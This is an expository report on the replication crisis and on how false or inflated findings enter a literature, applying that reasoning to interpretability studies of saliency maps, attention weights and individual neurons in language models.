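# How research fields build reliable knowledge when many early findings fail to replicate

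## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

In the early 2010s, researchers gave the name "replication crisis" to a problem in psychology, medicine and several other sciences. When independent teams retested published findings, many of the effects did not appear or were much smaller than first reported. The problem persists. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) found that only about half of the retested findings held up. Yet some fields with poor early records, including human genetics, went on to build reliable knowledge. Whether a field does this depends largely on how weak claims enter its literature and on what researchers do when a finding fails to replicate.

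Interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks produce their outputs, is a young field that raises the same concern. In *Zach Furman's Shortform*, a thread of notes on the forum LessWrong, Furman argued that three of its methods drew a surge of interest and then stalled: saliency maps (pictures meant to show which parts of an input mattered most to a network's output), the analysis of individual neurons, and sparse autoencoders (second networks trained to rewrite internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary). Each stalled when follow-up work found that much of the insight was noise, was easy to fake, or held only in hand-picked settings. Researchers then spend their time, he wrote, "debunking ghosts instead of building cumulative understanding". He blamed the lack of a public benchmark that would expose a bad idea early.

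The note is a few paragraphs long and does not argue the three cases individually. Furman softened it in a footnote, allowing that sparse autoencoders may still hold promise and that neuron analysis has its place. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University site, describes how text generation and reinforcement learning moved from the margins of AI to its centre, and favours judging interpretability claim by claim over dismissing the whole area. That seems right, but it requires some agreement on how to test a claim.

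### What interpretability researchers do

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training determines its settings, which are often billions of numbers. Developers design the training process but almost never know what procedure the finished network follows. Interpretability researchers try to find out, and those who work on *mechanistic* interpretability look for the internal computation itself. They can read every intermediate number the network produces, but it is hard to work out what the numbers do. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected the output, such as the pixels behind a photograph's label, but does not show the computation in between. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the internal activity, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present,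 but the network may not use it. Ablation is a more direct test of whether it does, in which researchers remove a component's activity, or replace it with an average, and see how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity into a dictionary of features, and researchers hope that each feature will match something a person can name.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual way of finding one. In a common test task, a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers score every connection by its contribution to the right answer, average the scores over many such sentences, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections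 that does the job. Then they ablate everything else. Faithfulness, in general how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes, here measures how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

Here m is the margin by which the network scores the correct answer above a wrong one, and m(nothing) is that margin with every component ablated. If the margin for "Mary" is 5 points in the whole network, 1 in the fully ablated network and 4.2 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.8, a level researchers commonly aim for.

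### Reproduction, robustness and replication

Suppose a baker claims that resting dough overnight makes taller loaves. She has baked ten loaves each way and recorded their heights. A friend who repeats her calculation is attempting a *reproduction*, which applies the same analysis to the same data. If he leaves out a burnt loaf, or compares medians instead of averages, he is checking *robustness*, which is how well the result holds up under other reasonable analyses. If he bakes new loaves, he is attempting a *replication*, which tests the same claim with independent evidence. A reproduction would not reveal, for example, that the baker always put the overnight loaves on the hotter shelf and that the heat, not the resting, made them taller.

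These meanings come from the Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). The Center, which campaigns for open research practices, admits that it added to the confusion by calling some of its projects "reproducibility projects" when they collected new data and were really replications. It also warns that a successful reproduction does not imply a successful replication. Robustness can also fail separately. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel and colleagues (2026) chose one claim from each of 100 studies and had at least five analysts reanalyse the original data behind each claim. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

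The same distinctions apply to the Mary-and-John circuit. Running the original code on the same network and sentences is a reproduction. Ablating with averages instead of zeros, or scoring the connections by another method, is a robustness check. A replication requires new sentences or another network.

### What counts as new evidence about a network

Rerunning the same code on a trained network is weak evidence that a researcher has explained the network correctly. The network doesn't change between runs, so the same prompts return practically the same numbers whether or not the explanation is right. Repeating a bread recipe is a stronger test, because each batch of dough differs in many small ways even when the same baker follows the same steps.

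Reruns catch carelessness, which is common. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator and applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research, twenty by AI agents and ten by people. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, though the evaluator counted an item as failed if it failed in any of three runs, which raises the figure. Most of the problems were mundane, such as missing packages. In one more serious case, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 because it had used only some of the examples, and the rerun gave 0.72.

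Rerunning the same code, however, repeats any mistake in it. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* rewrote a published simulation from its description and found that a coding error had caused one of the original results. The broad conclusion still held, but the explanation for it changed. According to the paper, a simple review of the code would probably not have caught the error.

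Researchers get better evidence for a claim by changing something that should not affect the result if the claim is true. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that researchers study particular "model instances", each the product of one architecture, one set of starting values and one body of training data. A finding from one instance rests on a sample of one, however many prompts the researcher used. Most work in the field has nevertheless fitted its interpretations to a fixed task and model, according to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025).

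A new model differs least from the original when it has the same design and is retrained from different random starting values. Trott compared nine such versions of each of four small language models, looking for attention heads (components that determine which earlier words the network draws on) that focus on the immediately preceding word. These heads emerged at about the same stage of training in all the versions, after roughly two billion words or word fragments, but their position in the network varied much more. A claim about when such heads develop therefore replicated well, better than a claim about where they sit would have. Trott measured only which words the heads attend to, and that is not enough to establish their function.

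Testing a circuit on new prompts can be just as revealing. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of the same task, for example with three people instead of two or a passive sentence instead of an active one, and tested whether the circuit found on one variant stayed faithful on another. They counted a failure only when the shortfall exceeded the variation expected from the choice of test prompts. They compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. In 43 pairs both circuits transferred, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. One circuit for recalling which object is in which box scored 0.93 when the question concerned the first object in the list and 0.27 when it concerned the eighth. Rerunning the original experiment would have returned 0.93 every time, so it would not have revealed the drop. The transfer rates depend on which variants the researchers wrote, and they also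 differ by task. For one simple task, completing a repeated sequence, both circuits transferred in every pair.

Repeating an analysis on a new task tests whether the result is specific to the original task, which studying the original task alone cannot show. If a circuit is supposed to explain how a network solves one problem, unrelated problems should yield noticeably different circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components recurred reliably across examples of a task but were not specific to it.

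Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which *any* outcome would be diagnostic evidence about an earlier claim. A success must raise confidence in the claim and a failure must lower it. If a researcher claims only that a circuit exists in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, its absence from a newer model doesn't count against the claim. Trying the newer model only tests how far the finding extends. If the claim was about language models in general, the same experiment is a replication. Interpretability researchers have trouble saying which kind of claim they are making because, as Trott observes, the field has no settled idea of what a representative sample of language models would be.

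### Effect size, significance and power

If the overnight loaves in the baker's notebook are on average one centimetre taller, that centimetre is the *effect size*. But loaves vary anyway, so ten of them could be that much taller by chance. A significance test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if resting the dough made no difference. When the probability falls below a threshold, by convention usually 5%, researchers call the result *statistically significant*. A significant result can still be unimportant, because with enough loaves even a difference of half a millimetre will be significant.

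A *false positive* is a significant result when no effect exists. At the 5% threshold, about one in twenty tests of a useless baking trick will produce one. The opposite error is missing a real effect. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. A study with 50% power to detect a one-centimetre difference will miss it half the time, so a failed replication with power that low is weak evidence against the original claim.

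Testing a circuit on ten thousand prompts instead of a hundred increases the power to detect small effects in that network but provides no evidence about other networks.

### What "cumulative" will mean

In this report, knowledge in a field is cumulative when later work can rely on earlier findings, the limits of those findings become known, and predictions improve as a result. Induction heads are a plausible example. These are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and help the model predict that the same word will follow it again. Trott notes that researchers have found them in models of various sizes and that they develop similarly during training, so researchers have good reason to expect them in a new language model. Researchers still disagree about which larger abilities these heads explain.

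Failed replications often reveal a finding's limits. Nosek and Errington describe Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts, which indicated that nerves signal by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat it, including Loewi's own, failed until researchers realised that he had first used winter frogs, whose hearts respond far more to the chemical than those of summer frogs. The finding still held, but with a condition that predicted when the experiment would work. Some other claims gain a new exception with each failure, until they no longer predict anything.

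By this definition, the share of early claims that replicate is a poor measure of a field's progress. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the reproducibility of results from how soon a scientific community finds the truth and how long it stays with it. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* reports dozens of replications but does not claim a definitive understanding of any of the original findings. It still counts the work as progress because the work identified errors and reduced uncertainty.

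A simulation shows how a high rate of failed replications may do little harm. In *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020) modelled a community that runs 100 exploratory studies in a world where 9% of the possible effects are real. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, the community would expect about seven true discoveries and four or five false positives, so more than a third of its positive findings would be wrong. The model compared replicating every positive result before publication with publishing straight away and replicating only the findings that attract interest, roughly the top tenth by citations. Both policies uncovered the same number of true and interesting effects. Replicating everything first took about ten extra studies, a tenth of the total effort, mostly on results that few people cared about. A false claim had a 0.25% chance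 of passing both the original test and a replication.

A lot depends on the proviso that the system be "properly managed". The simulated scientists are open about their results and count only replicated findings as knowledge. McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, likewise found that replication can work as a ratchet that gradually separates true hypotheses from false ones, but that whatever makes first findings unreliable makes the replications unreliable too. In the simulation, checking a claim takes one more study. If dozens of projects already use a weak method before anyone runs the decisive test, the error wastes far more work, and the waste continues if people keep building on the method afterwards. Furman was complaining about this kind of waste.

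## How false and inflated findings enter a literature

In Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulation, more than a third of the scientists' positive findings were false, even though the scientists made no mistakes and hid nothing. That share follows from how many true and false ideas they tested and how often their tests gave wrong results. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, the epidemiologist Ioannidis (2005) applied the same reasoning to whole fields of research. His essay has been cited thousands of times and prompted a long dispute over its title.

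### From 1,000 hypotheses to a share of true findings

A hypothetical field tests 1,000 hypotheses, each once. The *prior odds*, R, are the ratio of true to false hypotheses among them. If R is 0.1, about 91 are true and 909 are false. The false-positive rate, α, is 5%. The chance of missing a real effect is β, so the power is 1−β.

With 80% power, the researchers detect 73 of the 91 real effects. They also get 45 false positives, which is 5% of 909. They therefore announce 118 findings, of which 73 are true. The *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of positive findings that are true, is 73/118, or 0.62. The general formula is

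PPV = (1−β)R / ((1−β)R + α)

In the example, that is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.05). The number of hypotheses cancels out, so the share is the same whether a field tests a thousand or a million.

Here 38% of the findings are false, even with a 5% threshold, because the threshold lets through 5% of the false hypotheses, and there are ten of those for every true one.

If the studies are small and have only 20% power, the researchers detect 18 real effects instead of 73 but still get 45 false positives, so the PPV falls to 0.29. Low power causes researchers to miss real effects, and it also makes the findings they do report less trustworthy, because fewer of them are true.

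So far everyone has reported honestly. Ioannidis added a bias term, u, for the share of would-be negative results that researchers nevertheless report as positive. They might drop awkward participants, switch to a different outcome or distort the report. Suppose u is 0.2 and power is still 20%. Of the 73 real effects that the tests missed, researchers now report 15 anyway. Of the 864 false hypotheses that the tests correctly failed to support, they report 173. The PPV drops to 0.13. The formula becomes

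PPV = (1−β+uβ)R / ((1−β+uβ)R + α + u(1−α))

| Scenario (R = 0.1, α = 0.05) | True findings | False findings | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.8, no bias | 73 | 45 | 0.62 |
| Power 0.2, no bias | 18 | 45 | 0.29 |
| Power 0.8, u = 0.2 | 76 | 218 | 0.26 |
| Power 0.2, u = 0.2 | 33 | 218 | 0.13 |

### Which input matters most

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that the formula is simpler in odds. Without bias, the odds that a positive finding is true are R × (1−β)/α, where R is the prior odds. With α = 0.05, a positive result multiplies the prior odds by 4 if the study has 20% power, by 16 if it has 80% power, and by only 20 if it never misses a real effect.

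A perfect study's power can therefore make the odds that a positive finding is true about five times higher than a poor study's would, whereas the prior odds, R, differ between fields by factors of thousands. A large drug trial may start with R near 1. Ioannidis also described searching 100,000 genetic variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia, which makes R one in ten thousand. With 60% power and a 5% threshold, the search would find six real variants and about 5,000 false ones.

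The worst row of the table has a PPV of 0.13. Raising power to 0.8 would alone increase it to 0.26, removing the bias would increase it to 0.29, and raising the prior odds, R, to 1 would increase it to 0.60. Tightening the significance threshold tenfold, to 0.5%, would increase it to only 0.15, even if researchers collected enough extra data to keep power unchanged. Prior odds have the largest effect, but researchers can't raise them at will because the safest hypotheses are often the least worth testing.

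They have more control over bias, which also limits the PPV. In a later reply to critics, Ioannidis (2007) noted that as the ordinary errors approach zero, the PPV approaches R/(R+u). In the running example that is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, so no increase in sample size could make a typical finding more likely true than false. That would require u to be smaller than R.

### The winner's curse

A real effect can also enter the literature at the wrong size. Suppose resting dough overnight makes loaves one centimetre taller, and five bakers each run a small test with 20% power. At that power, a measured difference must reach about 1.75 cm to count as significant. The bakers might measure −0.1, 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.1 cm. These average 1.0 cm, the true effect. But only the last result is significant, and if only that baker publishes, readers will think resting dough adds 2.1 cm.

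This is the *winner's curse*, in which effects selected for being significant tend to be overestimated. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, significant results from many such tests would average about 2.25 cm, more than twice the true effect. With 80% power, the significance threshold would be 0.7 cm and the average about 1.1 cm. The curse therefore mostly affects small studies, and human geneticists later learned to correct for it.

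Inflated estimates also make replications more likely to miss real effects. A baker who believes the 2.25 cm figure and plans a new test with 80% power to detect it will bake too few loaves. Her test will have only about 24% power to detect the true one-centimetre effect, so she will probably find nothing significant and may conclude that the effect doesn't exist.

Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, found signs of the selection for significance that inflates reported effect sizes. From the pattern of significant results, they estimated that about 30% of the tests behind clinical trials in five medical journals would have come out significant, but 70% of the results in the abstracts were significant. Authors tend to put their best results in the abstract, so the gap may overstate how much they left out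 of the full articles. Even so, a reader who takes an effect size from an abstract is relying on a selected result.

### Undisclosed flexibility in analysis

Researchers can produce the bias in Ioannidis's model without fraud, through ordinary decisions that each seem reasonable. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) demonstrated this with a real experiment that reached an impossible conclusion, that hearing a song made students younger. The researchers had students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track, then asked for their birth dates. After adjusting for fathers' ages, they found that the students who heard the Beatles were 20.1 years old on average, compared with 21.5 for the others. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the song had no effect) was 0.040.

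The short report was truthful but omitted much of what the team had done. They had tested 34 students, not the 20 in the report, and had dropped a third group that heard a children's song. They had asked the students roughly a dozen questions, including how much they would enjoy eating at a diner. They had checked the results after every ten or so participants, with no stopping point set in advance. Without the adjustment for father's age, the p-value was 0.33.

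Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed, with 20 participants per group, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

| Choice that the researcher leaves open | False-positive rate at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to use, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
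| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

Repeatedly testing for significance during data collection is enough on its own to raise the rate of false positives. When there is no real effect, a researcher who starts with ten participants per group and tests again after adding each new participant to the groups, up to fifty per group, will still find a significant effect 22% of the time.

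In the running example, u = 0.2 raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 24%, which is between the rates for two and three open choices. If every study in a field left all four choices open, the PPV at R = 0.1 would be at most 0.14, even if every real effect came out significant.

Researchers can do all this without intending to. In roughly 30 psychology articles, Simmons and colleagues found that the cut-off for a response that was "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. Any of these cut-offs is defensible, and people are good at persuading themselves that the one that gave the result they wanted was right all along. Readers who see only the final analysis can't tell how many others the researchers tried first.

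The simulations show how much flexibility can raise the rate of false positives, but they don't measure its actual effect on the published literature. Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) observes that many articles have nevertheless cited the work as evidence of a high rate of false positives in psychology. There is some evidence that the practices are common. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at interim results. The survey didn't measure how many published findings depend on such decisions.

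### Are most findings really false?

Ioannidis wrote that it "can be proven" that most claimed findings are false. The formula can't prove this alone, because someone has to supply values for power, R and u. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that nobody can know the prior probabilities. The assumed prior greatly affects the result. Marginal Revolution's *Why Most Published Research Findings are False* (2005), a blog post explaining the argument, supposed that 200 of 1,000 hypotheses were true. With 80% power and no bias, that assumption gives a PPV of 0.80 instead of 0.62.

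The statisticians Goodman and Greenland (2007) argued in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature* that Ioannidis had built his conclusion into his assumptions. In his illustrations, a design's findings were more likely true than false only if he had assumed at least an even chance that they were true before the study. They traced this to two features of the model.

One problem is that the model treats every significant result alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.05. Goodman and Greenland calculated that, in a study with 80% power, a p-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds that the finding is true by 2.7, while a p-value of 0.001 multiplies them by 99. If the odds before the study were 0.1 (R = 0.1), the probability that the finding is true would be 0.21 for p = 0.05 and 0.91 for p = 0.001. The model's formula gives 0.62 for both.

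The other is bias, u, which Ioannidis set at 0.3 for exploratory epidemiological studies with good power and prior odds of 0.1, cutting their PPV from 0.62 to 0.20. Goodman and Greenland wanted evidence for such values and doubted that one number could cover very different practices. Suppose a heart drug fails to reduce deaths but clearly improves heart function. Researchers could truthfully emphasize the improvement, or they could manipulate the mortality data. The model counts both as turning a negative result into a positive one. Goodman and Greenland also argued that the model penalizes large exploratory searches twice for testing many unlikely candidates, first through low prior odds and again through the bias term.

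Ioannidis replied that his equations work with any significance threshold, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05. This answers only part of the objection, because a lower threshold still treats all p-values below it alike. He was more persuasive on bias. He wrote that many studies had documented it, and that the rates at which later research refuted findings agreed better with his estimates than with estimates that ignored bias.

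Goodman and Greenland also disputed Ioannidis's claim that findings in "hot" fields become less reliable as more teams pursue them. If ten teams test each hypothesis in the running example with 80% power, at least one will get a positive result for nearly every true hypothesis, but also for 40% of the false ones. Among hypotheses with at least one positive result, only 20% are true. Goodman and Greenland objected that each positive result is as reliable as before, with a PPV of 0.62. Both calculations are correct. A true hypothesis would get about eight positive results out of ten and a false one usually none or one, so readers who saw all ten results could easily tell true hypotheses from false ones. The problem Ioannidis described arises when teams don't report their negative results.

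Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, estimated the share of false positives from data instead of assuming it. They searched the abstracts of 77,430 papers in five major medical journals for p-values. Significant p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when no effect exists, and bunch near zero when effects are real. By fitting a mixture of these two patterns, they estimated that 14% of the significant results were false positives.

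Critics replied that p-values from abstracts are a poor sample, that the search mixed different types of study, and that several p-values from one abstract are not independent. Schimmack and Bartoš answered these last two complaints by using only clinical trials and one p-value per abstract. They also changed the question. It is hard to distinguish an effect of zero from a very small one, so they estimated the largest share of false positives compatible with the data:

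maximum false share = ((1 − d)/d) × (α/(1 − α))

Here d is the proportion of all tests, published or not, that come out significant. The formula requires no guess about R. An estimated d of 30% gives about 12%, and the fuller analysis gave 13%, with a plausible range of 8% to 21%. Estimates for single journals were much less certain. The one for *JAMA* was 29%, with a range of 15% to 55%. The formula assumes that the false-positive rate is actually 5%, so undisclosed flexibility could push the true share higher.

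These estimates contradict Ioannidis's title less than they seem to. His own figure for a large, well-run trial with even prior odds was a PPV of 0.85, meaning 15% of such findings are false. Schimmack and Bartoš note the agreement. The two sides disagree about how much of the literature resembles a good trial. Estimates also vary by subject area. *High-throughput analysis suggests differences in journal false discovery rate by subject area* found a higher rate in cancer journals than in general medical ones. The answer also depends on what counts as false. *Different methods* (2021), a Norwegian comment, calls 14% far too low and points to six highly cited observational studies, five of which it counts as "false positives", but that count includes real effects that were greatly exaggerated.

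The claim that most published findings are false therefore remains unproven for science as a whole, and it is probably wrong for major clinical trials. The formula behind it still holds, and Goodman and Greenland accepted its main lesson, that statistical significance alone does not make an implausible hypothesis plausible. A p-value of 0.04 deserves more trust in a field that tests a few well-supported ideas than in one that tests thousands.

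In the same model, replication helps much more when studies have high power and little bias. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, accepted Ioannidis's argument and showed that replication raises the PPV. In the running example with 80% power and no bias, a second positive result raises it from 0.62 to 0.96. With 20% power and bias (u = 0.2) in both studies, a second positive result raises it only from 0.13 to 0.18.

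### The same inputs in interpretability

In 2005 Ioannidis named artificial intelligence as an example of a field where analytical methods were still experimental and researchers reported only the "best" results. His model is an imperfect fit for interpretability research, but each of its inputs has a counterpart in that field.

Prior odds are low whenever researchers search widely. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and about 37,000 neurons, and a sparse autoencoder can add many thousands of features. If a researcher tests every neuron for a response to legal language and none truly responds, about 1,800 will still pass a 5% significance threshold by chance. *Noisy Hypotheses in the Age of Discovery Science* (Arias-Castro, 2016) showed that when hypotheses vastly outnumber real discoveries, researchers can't reliably pick out the real ones, even if nobody is biased. An interpretability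 paper has room for only a few neurons, usually the most striking, and readers seldom learn how many the researcher left out.

Chance is easier to control in a network than in a psychology laboratory, though. A researcher can easily rerun the test on a hundred thousand more passages and eliminate nearly all the neurons that passed by chance. This drives α towards zero and power towards one, which leaves the PPV near its maximum of R/(R+u). Bias then matters more than sample size. A neuron that responds to every contract may still not be a "legal neuron", because it may respond just as strongly to recipes and other text with numbered clauses. If the researcher looked only at the passages that activated it most, and those happened to be contracts, testing more contracts would only make the mistake look more certain.

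The winner's curse can arise whenever researchers rank results and report the top ones, even without a significance test. If a researcher scores all 144 heads in a model on a hundred prompts and reports the top five, those five probably owe part of their scores to luck with the prompts. Scoring them again on unused prompts would give a fairer figure. But if the researcher also tried several models and reported the one with the clearest result, the finding needs to be tested on another model, because new prompts won't correct for that choice.

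Interpretability researchers also have plenty of undisclosed flexibility in how they run their tests. Someone testing a circuit might choose between two ways of ablating components, three measures of success and four styles of prompt, which makes 24 combinations. If these were independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71%. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but readers can't work it out unless the researcher reports every combination tried and its result.

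Researchers in this field seldom run significance tests, so there is often no α to put into the formula. A *null baseline*, the result a method gives when there is nothing to find, can serve as a rough substitute. Suppose people can name a meaning for 60% of the features that a method extracts from a trained network. That result is much less impressive if they can also name a meaning for 50% of the features it extracts from an untrained network, which has learned nothing.

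The formula also requires each claim to be either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* addresses this problem for biomedical effects, which can have any size. Explanations of neural networks raise the same problem. The object-tracking circuit that Rai and colleagues tested was faithful for the first item in a list and mostly failed for the eighth, so calling the finding true or false would hide that difference. To calculate a PPV for interpretability, researchers would have to agree on how faithful an explanation must be, and over what range of inputs, to count as true.

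## Interpretability findings that later tests overturned or narrowed

Researchers have tested all three methods that Furman thought had stalled: saliency maps, the analysis of single neurons, and sparse autoencoders. They have also tested two related claims, that attention weights explain a language model's answers and that a technique called causal tracing shows where to change a stored fact. Some of the original claims turned out to be false, and others were true only in a narrower form. In two cases, other researchers then found faults in the test.

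### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map, called the gradient, shows how much the network's score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, so researchers developed cleaner variants. One, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values while tracing the score back through the network. In the resulting picture of a bird, the outline stands out sharply, and viewers can easily believe that the network recognised the bird by that outline.

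In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output to the input, until no trained weights remained, and redrew the maps at each step. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

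The gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did those of a method called GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, as did those of Guided GradCAM, which combines the two methods. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as important, although the network could do no better than guess on new digits. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

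For some methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Integrated Gradients multiplies a kind of averaged gradient by the image itself, so the bird remained visible after several rounds of randomisation. But the method also records whether each pixel counts for or against the label. When Adebayo and colleagues kept those signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, a change that anyone judging by eye would have missed.

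Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could have produced the failures. If a picture contains only a digit on a blank background, even an untrained network may respond mostly to the digit. Its map would then match the trained network's even if the saliency method worked perfectly. So they built tasks in which they knew which part of the picture held the answer. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some images of digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both networks were 99% accurate. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The plain gradient did equally well.

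Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, also found that the test favours noisy methods such as the gradient, because it gives better scores to maps that change more, and a map of pure random noise changes completely every time. When they instead blurred parts of each image and checked whether the map's scores matched the changes in the network's prediction, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients. They also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after randomisation. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make it affect the prediction, so the map should leave the lake blank before and after.

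These objections rule out using the randomisation test to rank methods, and they refute the strongest reading of the 2018 result, that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the network. The problem remains for an ordinary photograph of one bird, where a working network and a random one can give nearly the same map. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map that doesn't depend on the network cannot explain it. Researchers still use the test as a minimum requirement, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image classifier.

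### Attention weights as explanations

In the 2010s, many neural networks for language processed a text word by word and then combined the results using attention weights. To classify a film review, for example, a network gave each position in the text a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and based its classification on the weighted average. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the coloured text as the reason for the classification.

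Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explained a model's predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. Moving the weights to different words should also change the prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news articles, hospital records and several other kinds of text.

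Attention and the gradient agreed only weakly. On a scale where 1 means that two measures rank the words identically and 0 means no relation, their average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the difference arose because, by the time the more complex network assigns weights, its representation of each position may contain information from every other word in the text. A high weight at the position of "waste" therefore need not mean that the word "waste" mattered.

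Changing a network's attention weights often had little effect on its prediction. In one negative review, the network had put most weight on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling that review's weights typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. There were exceptions, such as hospital records that indicated diabetes. Changing the weights for those records did change the prediction, probably because only a few words in each record indicated the diagnosis.

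Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the evidence of weak agreement convincing but disputed the second experiment, in which Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for every text without changing the part of the network that computes them. A typical review has 179 words and there is only one number to match, so it is easy to find another combination of weights that works. This doesn't show that any network would have learned to produce that combination.

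Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the networks needed learned attention weights by forcing the weights to be equal. On two of the news tasks, the networks performed almost as well as before, with F1 scores of 0.960 instead of 0.964 and 0.934 instead of 0.942. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) There was therefore little reason to expect that changing the weights on those tasks would matter. They then succeeded in training complete networks to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words, although the weights could not differ as much as in the earlier experiment.

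Finally, they gave each set of weights to a much simpler network that saw each word without its context. If the substitute weights were as good an explanation as the original ones, they should have been as useful to this network.

| Where the simple network's weights came from | Diabetes | Anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
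| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four tasks, the original attention weights were much more useful than the substitutes, so they carry information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that a network can reach the same predictions with different weights, and they warned against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision. Both papers are compatible with treating attention weights as a clue to which words mattered that another method has to confirm.

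Others doubted that the clue was worth much. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to measure each word's importance when saliency methods are designed for that, though those methods had by then run into the trouble described above. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied only tasks where attention agreed with other importance measures, and concluded from experiments with people that it still could not serve as an explanation. A survey, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), said the dispute was unlikely to end soon. Part of the dispute is about definitions, since an explanation that people find plausible may not be faithful to how the network works, and more experiments on the networks can't settle which kind a user needs.

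### Single neurons in BERT

To find out what a neuron does, researchers commonly run a large collection of text through the network, read the sentences that activate the neuron most, and label it with anything they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer asked about the meaning of songs, so it looked like a neuron for song titles.

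The team then repeated the procedure on the same network with other texts. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron responded most to historical events introduced by a date. In sentences from novels, it responded most to descriptions of people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The top examples from each set of texts shared a clear theme, but the theme was different for each set.

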